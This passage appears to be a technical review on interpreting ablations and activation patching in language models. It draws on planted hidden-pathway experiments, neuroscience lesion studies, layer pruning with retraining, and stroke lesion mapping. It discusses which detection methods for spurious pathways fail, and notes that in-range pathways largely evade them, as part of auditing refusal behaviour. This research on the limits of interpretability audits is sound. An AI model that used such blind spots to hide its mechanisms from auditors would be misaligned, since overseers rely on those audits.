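That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed, which shortens it. The original definition of patching requires a direction of unit length, but Wu and colleagues did not rescale the shortened one. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the three numbers and both directions reduce to it. Without rescaling, both fail. Since the two directions get the same result either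 way, the toy network can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in GPT-2's MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream in their replication. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that closes half the gap matters when several contribute to an answer, since three like it would change the answer reliably. Makelov and colleagues had also reported illusory directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they trained each on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply produce the one answer it was trained on.

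The two groups disagreed less about how common the geometry is. Wu and colleagues expect natural activations to vary along directions that later weights ignore. They accept that cases like the one in the MLP block will be common, and regard them as facts about how networks represent information. Geiger, from Wu's group, later joined the other group as a coauthor on the conference version of its paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* still argues in its abstract that activating dormant pathways should be common in practice.

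Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler check that compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation that contains it. They prove that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the toy network, the illusory direction raises the output by 4, a direction perpendicular to it lowers it by 4, and the third number raises it by 4, which gives the correct total of 4.

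Published results often fail this check. On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating concepts, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match a target effect instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared. The excess therefore came mainly from the training objective, and a larger effect is not better evidence that a learned direction carries the concept. The same caution applies to any safety-related direction found by maximising its effect.

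### Planted pathways with known answers

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions work for the right reason, so researchers can't measure how well a detector performs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

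activity = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a direction. The threshold b lies slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's decisions stay the same. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold switches the unit on. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half responded to directions in which natural activity varies a lot and half to directions in which it hardly varies.

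The pathways came in four families:

| Family | Where the planted units send their output | Can a single unit's activity reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the residual stream, from new units | Yes |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range | No |

Liu and Chen ran every intervention with the pathways on and with them off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. The study covers 1,405,500 interventions and 928 configurations, some of which have no planted pathways, for comparison. The interventions ranged from patching a whole activation to "restricted" DAS, which is not allowed to use the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal.

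DAS often used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with one of the first three families present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mostly on the planted pathways. Restricted DAS succeeded less often, but in GPT-2 all of its successes with these families came from those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, ordinary DAS relied on the planted pathways for 0.2% to 7% of its successes in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

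Liu and Chen also tried penalising DAS in GPT-2 for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the first three families fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways.

### Distance at the intervention site

Liu and Chen tested whether measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones can reveal a hidden pathway, using several distances as detectors. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models and two tasks.

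| Detector | First three families | In-range family |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the local plane of natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test for harmlessness | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers, without clamping | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
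| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two distances often did worse than chance, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction and how they vary together, did well in some settings and badly in others.

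Researchers draw conclusions about mechanisms from successful interventions, and among these the nearest-neighbour distance fails to identify the ones dominated by a planted pathway. The same distances look more useful when the comparison also includes failed interventions, where the nearest-neighbour distance scores between 0.53 and 0.84 at this task.

The *reward-lens* library still relies on distance at the patched site, flagging a patch if its Mahalanobis distance from clean activations exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the score difference between two answers by less than 10%, and pernicious otherwise. But the size of an effect doesn't show which pathway produced it, so a patch to a component with a genuine, strong effect would be labeled pernicious whenever the library flagged it.

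The threshold is also doubtful. The reward models tested with the library have 4,096-dimensional activations. If these follow a normal distribution, a typical clean activation lies at a Mahalanobis distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096. Unless the library rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests whether the decision depends on unusual activity in the later layers. It doesn't need labels showing which interventions are genuine.

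1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. For every later MLP neuron, record the range of its activity at the last token in each group, leaving out the top and bottom 0.1%.
2. Carry out the intervention and record the model's answer and its lead, meaning its logit minus the other answer's.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron into the range recorded for ordinary runs with the same answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer works from the clamped output of the ones before it.
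4. Record how far the lead falls, and divide by the median lead in ordinary runs. If the lead does not fall, the score is 0.

Suppose an intervention makes the model answer "she" with a lead of 3, and the median lead in ordinary runs is 4. If "he" leads by 1 after clamping, the lead for "she" has fallen by 4, from 3 to −1. Dividing that drop by the median lead gives a score of 4/4 = 1. Harmless divergence along directions that don't affect the later neurons scores 0.

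When single units left their natural range, this test scored at least 0.82 for every model and task. The result for the silent family is mainly a sanity check, because clamping a normally silent unit comes close to switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the labels. Scores were just as high for the hijack and distributed families, which use neurons that are active in ordinary runs.

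The scores are also somewhat unstable. For one GPT-2 configuration, repeating the experiment on different hardware lowered the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the detector's score from 0.86 to 0.76.

The test did much worse on the in-range family, with scores between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Clamping each neuron separately keeps the later layers' activity inside a box. Natural activity may fill only a disc within that box, in which case the corner at (r, r) passes the test even though no prompt produces it.

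Another version of the test is meant to catch these combinations. It finds the 30 ordinary activations with the same answer that are most similar to the current one, projects the current activation onto the space in which they vary, and then clamps. This raised the in-range family's scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. On the pronoun task the scores were 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

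### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often models have such pathways naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the main clamping test to unaltered models, counting a success as suspicious if its score exceeded 1. They also included the name-completion task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, no more than 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task.

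Even restricted DAS appeared sound in GPT-2 and Pythia. When Liu and Chen excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and only the largest component of natural variation, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the directions they excluded, as Wu and colleagues' account would predict.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one component excluded, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task were suspicious, as were 10 of its 71 on the pronoun task. Excluding four components gave similar shares. All these cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs but whose activations were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the true mechanism is unknown and later components may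 compensate when the test clamps others.

These results are reassuring about ordinary patching only for pathways the test can detect. On the planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the first three families but at most 2.6% in the in-range family. The test clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could also miss pathways that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, inside the network, DAS exceeded whole-state patching mostly through attention.

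### From unexpected successes to deficits

Liu and Chen's interventions are all meant to produce a particular answer, so using the clamping test on a deficit after an ablation goes beyond their experiments. The two toy models of remote disruption described earlier show that the test could work in some cases and fail in others.

In one case, the ablation makes a later unit lower every output by 4, so an output of 1 ("yes") becomes −3 ("no"). Clamping the unit to its ordinary value of 0 restores the output to 1 and the answer to "yes". The output has moved by 4 and the usual lead is 1, so the test gives a score of 4, which correctly indicates remote disruption.

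In the other, ReLU(4 + t − 3), removing the 4 makes the unit output 0 even when the right answer is "yes". Since 0 is also the unit's ordinary output when the answer is "no", clamping changes nothing and the score is 0. The deficit is still remote disruption, but this shows only in the unit's input, which is −2 instead of the 0 or 2 seen in ordinary runs.

A low score after an ablation would therefore not rule out remote disruption, especially if the ablation silences later neurons instead of driving their activations too high. The test also needs ordinary runs with the same output for comparison. If an ablated model complies with a harmful request, an auditor can compare that run with the intact model complying with harmless ones, but if the ablated model produces incoherent text, there are no ordinary runs to compare it with. Liu and Chen's version of the test compares two possible answers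 at a single token, while a refusal usually spans a whole sentence.

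## What recovery after a lesion shows

Neuroscientists often interpret a lesion's effect by checking whether the behaviour comes back. If an animal loses a skill when researchers silence a brain region but performs it normally a few days after they destroy that region, the region probably did not store the skill. A model with fixed weights cannot recover in this way, but brief retraining makes a comparable recovery possible.

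### Lever presses and birdsong

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested whether two skills that survive permanent damage to certain brain regions also survive temporary silencing of those regions.

The first skill was pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat develops its own stereotyped movements as it learns this. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai and colleagues (2015) had found that rats that lost their motor cortex after training still made these movements from the first day of renewed training, while rats that lost it before training never learned them.

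Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The rats hit the target interval much less often and their paw movements became disorderly. The researchers estimated that the drug affected a smaller volume than the earlier lesions had removed, yet it did more harm. In one rat that received both treatments, the lowest dose of the drug impaired performance, but ten days after a permanent lesion the rat pressed the lever as well as before.

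The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which generates the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. They injected muscimol into Nif in five others. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, so the drug probably had not leaked into HVC.

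The researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current, to find out what happens in the two days after a lesion. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of 11 birds. In these four, HVC's background activity fell immediately, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, the time it took to regain about two thirds of the lost activity. The four birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average, though some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their song was reliably normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was normal by the third. Across all the birds, HVC's activity changed more in those that lost more of Nif, which suggests that this loss caused the change.

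Neither skill needed practice to recover. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons became more excitable to make up for the missing input. They simulated HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons. Without Nif's input, activity travelled along the chain more slowly and often stopped early, until the neurons adjusted their firing thresholds. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after the lesion, then recovered. The researchers could not rule out other mechanisms. An earlier attempt to silence Nif temporarily had found no obvious effect on song, although they question the drug doses it used.

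Giulio Tononi, who co-wrote the diaschisis review with Carrera, told Williams in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that people could have suspected such remote effects, but that nobody had shown them so explicitly.

### Instructive and permissive areas

Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive for a behaviour if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and cannot get elsewhere. A permissive area contributes no such information or computation, but other areas need its activity to work normally, so the behaviour fails when that activity suddenly stops. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song, and motor cortex for the lever presses. Each label applies only to a particular behaviour, since young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation.

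In a model, losing an instructive component causes local loss and losing a permissive one causes remote disruption. In the toy model ReLU(4 + t − 3), the answer component is instructive and the constant component is permissive.

Function may recover after a lesion because another area has taken over, so recovery does not always mean that the lesioned area was permissive. In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that produce saccades, the rapid eye movements that shift the gaze. According to *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), destroying either area disrupts saccades only briefly, while destroying both has lasting effects. This suggests two independent routes. But when researchers temporarily inactivated the colliculus and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, they evoked saccades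 only about half the time, and the eyes landed erratically.

Bell and Bultitude conclude that the surviving structure can compensate, but only after a delay. The songbird results suggest another explanation. The frontal eye field's route may always have been sufficient, and the sudden loss of input from the colliculus may have temporarily disrupted the brainstem circuits. Recordings from those circuits could help decide between these explanations.

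Results from the auditory cortex conflict in a similar way. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, report that rodents can often still detect sounds and distinguish pitches after permanent damage, whereas some temporary inactivations severely impair both abilities. In carnivores such as cats and ferrets, however, both methods severely impair precise sound localisation. Remote disruption that fades with time is a poor explanation for this shared deficit, although permanent lesions can also make connected regions degenerate.

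Animals may also recover by solving the task in another way. Damage to the auditory cortex severely impairs the ability to tell a rising tone from a falling one if both cover the same range of frequencies. The impairment is mild if the ranges only partly overlap, because the animal can then use the first or last pitch instead of the direction. An experiment that allows this shortcut will understate what the cortex does.

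### Silencing the visual cortex in three stages

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tried to separate the two roles with reversible silencing. They trained mice to lick when a faint striped pattern appeared, and measured the lowest contrast the mice could detect. Removing the primary visual cortex (V1) from one hemisphere made detection worse, and the mice recovered only partly over the following week. However, many cells in the visual part of the thalamus had also died, so the lasting deficit might not have come from losing V1 itself.

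In 13 other mice, the researchers modified V1's excitatory neurons so that light would silence them. For six days the light came on in a third of trials, and detection was much worse in those trials. For the next six days it stayed on throughout each roughly hour-long session, and detection recovered. Then the researchers went back to silencing V1 in a third of trials, and the deficit reappeared on the first day.

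V1 worked normally between sessions, so the main explanations for the recovery make different predictions:

| Explanation for the recovery | Start of each session with constant light | Return to occasional light |
|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and other areas adjust lastingly | Good | No deficit |
| V1 is permissive, and the adjustment lapses between sessions | Poor | Deficit |
| The mice permanently relearn the task without V1 | Good | No deficit |
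| The mice normally use V1, and use another source only while it is unavailable | Good | Deficit |
| What the mice did | Good | Deficit |

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, and that other areas can replace it when it stays silent. Under Otchy and colleagues' stricter definition, V1 would not be instructive, because the information is also available elsewhere. The terms used for models avoid this conflict, because the deficit from silencing V1 is local loss if V1 normally supplies the information, whether or not other areas can also supply it.

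The constant light reduced V1's firing by only 76%, so the mice may have learned to use V1's remaining signal instead of another area. To test whether an adjustment lapsed overnight, the researchers looked at the first fifth of each session, about 11 minutes, which could miss a lapse if the mice readjusted within a minute or two. According to the main text, the mice had recovered by the first full day of constant silencing, but the p-values in a figure caption imply that they had not. The evidence for recovery by the sixth day is consistent.

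### Second lesions and downstream recordings

If another area has taken over the lost function, destroying that area should bring the deficit back. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments that reached opposite results. Leyton and Sherrington removed the whole arm area of the motor cortex on one side in apes. The animals lost control of the arm at first but recovered most skills, including peeling a banana. Removing the adjacent cortex and the motor cortex of the other hemisphere caused no new impairment in that arm, so the researchers could not find what had taken over. Glees and Cole removed smaller patches in monkeys, which learned to open puzzle boxes again. Removing the surrounding cortex as well brought the weakness back. Lopes and colleagues point to the size of the lesions as an important difference.

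A new deficit after a second lesion doesn't prove that the destroyed areas supported the recovery, because the deficit may come from remote disruption, as it may have after the first lesion. If the second lesion causes no deficit, it rules out only the areas it destroyed as the source of the recovery.

Recordings from downstream areas provide separate evidence. HVC's old activity pattern returned along with the finches' song, which suggests that HVC itself recovered and no other region replaced it. But behaviour can also recover without a full return of the old activity. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) chronically silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a region that finches need for singing, which severely disrupted the song for about two months. The song then recovered precisely, even though the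 region's activity had only partly returned to normal.

Other cells may take over even when testing immediately follows silencing. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. When these cells were silenced, others that had been quiet became active in real time.

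Whether an animal counts as recovered also depends on the test. Lopes and colleagues found that rats without motor cortex crossed an obstacle course about as well as intact rats, but coped badly when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. An auditor who checked a model's recovery only on routine harmful requests could miss a similar weakness.

### Retraining a model after removing layers

The closest equivalent in language models comes from attempts to make them cheaper to run. Researchers delete whole layers and then briefly train the remaining model, which they call "healing". *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) explains the need for healing in terms close to remote disruption. After the deletion, the next surviving layer receives the vector that used to enter the first deleted layer, and its weights are not suited to that input.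 To keep this mismatch small, Gromov and colleagues delete the block of layers whose input and output point in the most similar directions.

Each model was healed with 5,000 training steps on ordinary web text, a total of 164 or 328 million tokens. The original weights stayed frozen, and the training adjusted only small matrices added to the MLP blocks. The rank of these matrices, which limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in, was as low as 2 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

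Healing helped next-token prediction much more than it helped accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 models stayed close to their original MMLU accuracy until they had lost about half their layers, then dropped to guessing, and healing improved these results only modestly. Next-token prediction collapsed at about the same point without healing, but with healing it stayed near its original level and declined slowly as more layers were removed.

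Gromov and colleagues also tried the cruder rule of deleting the deepest layers except the last. Accuracy on the question-answering tests fell rapidly towards chance before healing, but after healing the results were nearly as good as with the careful choice. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs damage at the gap and does not add knowledge. It suggests that the extra harm from the cruder rule was mostly mismatch, because a little training on general text removed nearly all of it. But the deleted layers may also have done something simple that the model could quickly relearn.

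*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) later found that models that lost 25% of their layers performed almost equally well after healing, even when the layers had been chosen at random. Choosing layers by their effect on accuracy gave a normalised score of 60.5%, choosing them by similarity gave 59.6%, and random removal was competitive. But when 50% of the layers were removed, the scores were 42.2% for choosing by accuracy, 31.2% for similarity and 20.5% for random removal. The study used its test data to decide when to stop training, so the absolute scores may be too high.

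The result at 25% is a warning for auditors because they cannot tell from the score after healing which of two explanations is right. Either the tasks did not depend on any particular layers, or training replaced what the missing layers had done.

Some abilities return only in part. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports on two 7-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, with seven layers removed from each. The researchers fine-tuned them on self-generated data and then used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The models improved at mathematics but still did worse than the originals.

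How much loss survives retraining depends on which weights the training may change, so the surviving loss is not necessarily local. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) compared several kinds of training after removing 25% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training small added matrices like those of Gromov and colleagues gave an average accuracy of 38.6% on eight tests. Training only the output stage and the last remaining layer gave 51.1%, and also training the layer before it gave 55.4%. An auditor who had tried only the first method would have overestimated the permanent damage.

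### Repair or relearning

The main objection to using recovery as evidence is that training can reteach a model a function it has lost. Suppose an auditor ablates a component, refusals stop, and the auditor then retrains the model on examples of refusals. If the model starts refusing again, the component may have been permissive, or the model may have relearned to refuse.

A small training budget makes relearning less likely but does not rule it out, because some functions are easy to learn. Auditors can calibrate the budget by giving the same training to a model that never learned to refuse. If that model starts refusing about as quickly as the ablated one, the recovery is weak evidence of repair.

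Retraining on unrelated data is a stronger control. If the training text contains no harmful requests or refusals and the model still starts refusing again, the lesion probably left intact what the model needs to refuse. A failure to recover is harder to interpret, because the text may never have exercised the damaged part of the model.

The training may also change an intact model, so the auditor should train one the same way for comparison. If the intact model also refuses more often afterwards, some of the ablated model's apparent recovery may be a general effect of the training.

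The auditor can also restrict training to offsets, the constants a model adds to its activations, or to the scaling factors in its normalisation steps. The toy model shows why this helps. With the constant component zeroed, the later unit computes ReLU(t − 3), which is always 0. Changing its offset from −3 to +1 gives

ReLU(t + 1) = 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no"

which is exactly the original behaviour. With the answer component zeroed instead, the unit computes ReLU(4 − 3) for both answers, and no change of offset can make the outputs differ. In this case, offset-only training repairs remote disruption but cannot repair local loss.

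A real model has many offsets. Changing them can correct a mismatch, but it could also push the model towards refusing everything, as steering can, so the auditor has to check that the model still answers harmless requests.

Gromov and colleagues also suggest healing a model by training the layers before the gap to reproduce the vector that the deleted layers used to pass on. This may work well for compression, but it is a poor diagnostic test. The vector includes any information the deleted layers had added, so this method explicitly trains the remaining layers to replace the deleted ones.

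Even offset-only training can cause a takeover. Suppose the toy model also has a backup unit that receives t by another route and adds ReLU(t − 1) to the later unit's input. The backup unit outputs 0 for both answers, so it contributes nothing in the intact model. If the answer component is removed and training changes the backup unit's offset from −1 to 0, the backup unit outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the model can distinguish the answers again. The original deficit was still local loss, because the intact model relied on the answer component. A second ablation shows the takeover, since removing the backup unit has no effect on the original model but breaks the retrained one.

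## Errors in mapping symptoms to lesion locations

In the animal experiments on recovery, researchers made the lesions on purpose. Neurologists who study people have to work with whatever damage a stroke or an operation leaves, so they compare many patients and look for damaged locations shared by those with a given symptom. This comparison can identify the wrong location even when every distant region works normally. It also doesn't account for diaschisis, the change of function in intact regions connected to the damaged one.

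### A test at every location

The usual method is voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping (VLSM). A voxel is a small cube in a brain scan, often about 2 millimetres wide.

1. Scan a large group of patients and record who has the symptom, or how severe it is.
2. Mark the damaged voxels on each scan, and fit the scan to a standard template so that a given voxel means the same place in every brain.
3. Exclude voxels that too few patients have damaged.
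4. At each remaining voxel, test whether patients with damage there have the symptom more often, or more severely, than patients without.
5. Correct for the number of tests, and report the voxels that still pass.

Lesion mapping needs a correction for multiple tests because it involves so many voxels. If a researcher tests 90,000 voxels that have nothing to do with the symptom at a threshold of 0.01, about 900 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about one in nine million. In a permutation test, the researcher instead shuffles the symptom scores among the patients thousands of times, records the strongest result anywhere in the brain each time, and accepts a result from the unshuffled data only if it is stronger than nearly all of these.

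Settings vary between studies. *Neuroimaging Correlates of Post‐Stroke Pain After Ischemic Stroke* required at least 5% of patients to have damage at a voxel, controlled for lesion volume and used 10,000 permutations. *Network‐level disconnectivity tracks poststroke depressive symptom improvement* required 10% and limited the expected share of false positives among the voxels that passed.

In *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) say that lesion mapping can identify regions a function needs, whereas scans of healthy brains only show which regions are involved in it. Auditors use ablation to make the same kind of claim about necessity. But strokes are not randomly assigned to patients. In *Rethinking causality and data complexity in brain lesion-behaviour inference and its implications for lesion-behaviour modelling*, Sperber (2020) therefore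 questioned how far lesion mapping can establish causes, since whatever determines where lesions fall can also create a false link between a location and a symptom.

### Damage that follows blood vessels

Voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping (VLSM) tests each voxel as if damage there were independent of damage elsewhere. But in a stroke, a blocked artery cuts off blood to all the tissue it supplies, so neighbouring voxels tend to be damaged together, in patterns that recur across patients.

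Suppose damage to either half of area A causes a deficit, while area B is not involved. B lies close to the artery that supplies A, so any stroke that reaches A also damages B.

| Damaged tissue | Patients | Patients with the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Front of A, and B | 20 | 20 |
| Back of A, and B | 20 | 20 |
| B only | 5 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 55 | 0 |

All 40 patients with the deficit have damage to B, compared with only 5 of the 60 without it. Half of the affected patients have damage to the front of A, and the other half to the back, so a test at each voxel finds the strongest association in B. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix this error, because the association is not due to chance. Recruiting more patients with the same kinds of stroke makes the wrong answer more statistically significant.

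Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large this error is. They used the real lesions of 581 stroke patients but simulated the symptoms, because nobody knows for certain which location a real symptom depends on. For each of 90,469 voxels, they supposed that a deficit depended on that voxel alone, and labelled patients as affected if their lesions included it. They then ran an ordinary VLSM analysis and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the cluster that the analysis found.

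The average error in location was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the arteries. Locations in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches, and locations in the cortex shifted towards the white matter beneath. If the surrounding damage had been random, the errors would have pointed in all directions and averaged out.

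That figure depends on measuring from the centre of the cluster. A researcher who looked only for the strongest result would have done much better, because in these simulations the chosen voxel always passes the test and no other voxel can have a stronger association with the deficit. The next set of simulations is harder to dismiss, because the error was similar from either point. Mah and colleagues supposed that a deficit followed, with a probability of 90%, whenever a lesion destroyed at least 20% of a Brodmann area, one of the regions in a standard map of the cortex. The average error was 15.9 mm from the centre of the cluster and 15.2 mm from its most significant voxel.

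Mah and colleagues also simulated a deficit that damage to either of two distant areas could cause. They chose areas 39 and 44, which some researchers had linked to spatial neglect, a failure to notice things on one side. VLSM placed the deficit mostly outside both areas, with its centre in the superior temporal gyrus, where another group had located neglect using real patients. Mah and colleagues conclude only that VLSM would produce that group's result if areas 39 and 44 were the true location, not that they are.

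### Correcting for lesion size

Large lesions cause more deficits than small ones, so a voxel damaged mainly by large lesions can seem to matter for almost any symptom. Researchers usually control for lesion volume, which in effect compares patients with lesions of about the same size.

Mah and colleagues object that adjusting for lesion size introduces a new distortion by understating the effects of cortical damage. Lesions that involve the cortex tend to be larger than those confined to deeper tissue. If damage to a cortical area causes a deficit, part of its effect will therefore look like an effect of size, and the adjustment will remove it.

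In simulations on 274 stroke patients, Sperber and Karnath (2017, *Impact of correction factors in human brain lesion-behavior inference*) found that controlling for lesion size and excluding rarely damaged voxels markedly reduced the misplacement compared with uncorrected VLSM. Mah and colleagues' figures come from analyses without a size correction, so they probably overstate the error in studies that use one. But the correction works only to the extent that lesion size, a single number, represents the whole pattern of damage. Even if all the lesions in the example with areas A and B were the same size, VLSM would still identify B.

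### Analysing the whole pattern of damage

Multivariate methods analyze all the voxels together. Mah and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, a program that learns a weight for every voxel and predicts a deficit from the weighted sum of the damaged ones. In the simulation with areas 39 and 44, it detected 80% of the affected patients and correctly classified 97% of the others as unaffected. The voxels with the largest weights lay in the two areas that determined the deficit.

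The table shows how this can work. Counting 1 for damage and 0 for no damage,

deficit = front of A + back of A + 0 × B

predicts every patient correctly, and B gets no weight. But this depends on the five patients with damage to B alone. Without them, B is damaged exactly when one half of A is, and no method can tell from these patients which area matters.

Nachev (2014) stressed in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a reply to Karnath, that mapping the brain from strokes requires multivariate methods because the lesions have a complicated structure. This is true whatever the structure of the function, even if it depends on a single area.

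Later simulations by Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) mostly support Mah and colleagues' paper. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* simulated deficits that depended on one brain area, or on two areas that interacted in various ways. Methods that tested areas one at a time wrongly implicated several areas even when only one was responsible, and even after accounting for lesion size. Multivariate methods were considerably more accurate. Nachev co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

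Multivariate methods have their own problems. They estimate tens of thousands of weights from a few hundred patients, and Mah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to decide which weights are large enough to count. A method that succeeds with two areas also may not succeed with five. *Artificial intelligence and stroke imaging* describes the best design for such models as still debated. The details of an analysis can matter as much as the type of method. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues ran 384,780 analyses of simulated behaviour on scans from 959 stroke survivors and found that the results depended strongly on how researchers combined these details.

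### Severed fibres and remote dysfunction

Even a method that finds exactly which damage causes a symptom may not find the tissue that performs the function. A small stroke in the white matter can cut the fibres between two cortical areas that work together. Voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping (VLSM) then marks the white matter, which carries the signals but doesn't process them. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* proposes this explanation for neglect in patients whose strokes spared the cortex.

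Remote dysfunction, which an ordinary structural scan doesn't show, causes a similar mistake. Monai, Silvestri and colleagues (2023), in *Case report*, describe a 52-year-old man with right frontal lobe damage after tumour surgery. He had difficulty with visuospatial tasks, which the frontal damage did not directly explain. A PET scan showed reduced glucose use in parts of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The structural scan showed no lesion there, so a VLSM study would have counted that tissue as intact. He also had repeated episodes of delirium, and a single case cannot establish that the occipital changes caused his difficulties.

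In these errors, the damage that voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping identifies does cause the symptom, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the damaged tissue normally performs the lost function. Better statistics can't correct this mistake, because it lies in how the researcher interprets the result. An auditor makes the same mistake by concluding that an ablated component performs a function when the ablation disrupted other components that perform it.

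### Lesion network mapping

Lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that amnesia, for example, can follow damage outside the hippocampus. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 to look for a network that all these places are connected to.

The researcher marks each patient's lesion on a standard brain template, then uses scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest to measure how closely activity at the lesion's location rises and falls with activity everywhere else in each brain. Averaging over the healthy brains gives one connectivity map per lesion. The researcher then combines the maps of all patients with the symptom, for example by keeping the voxels connected to at least 75% of the lesions.

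Lesion network mapping needs no scan of the patients' own brain activity, so it works with ordinary hospital records and old case reports. But it does not measure diaschisis, because it finds regions that would normally be connected to the damaged tissue, whether or not they malfunction in the patient.

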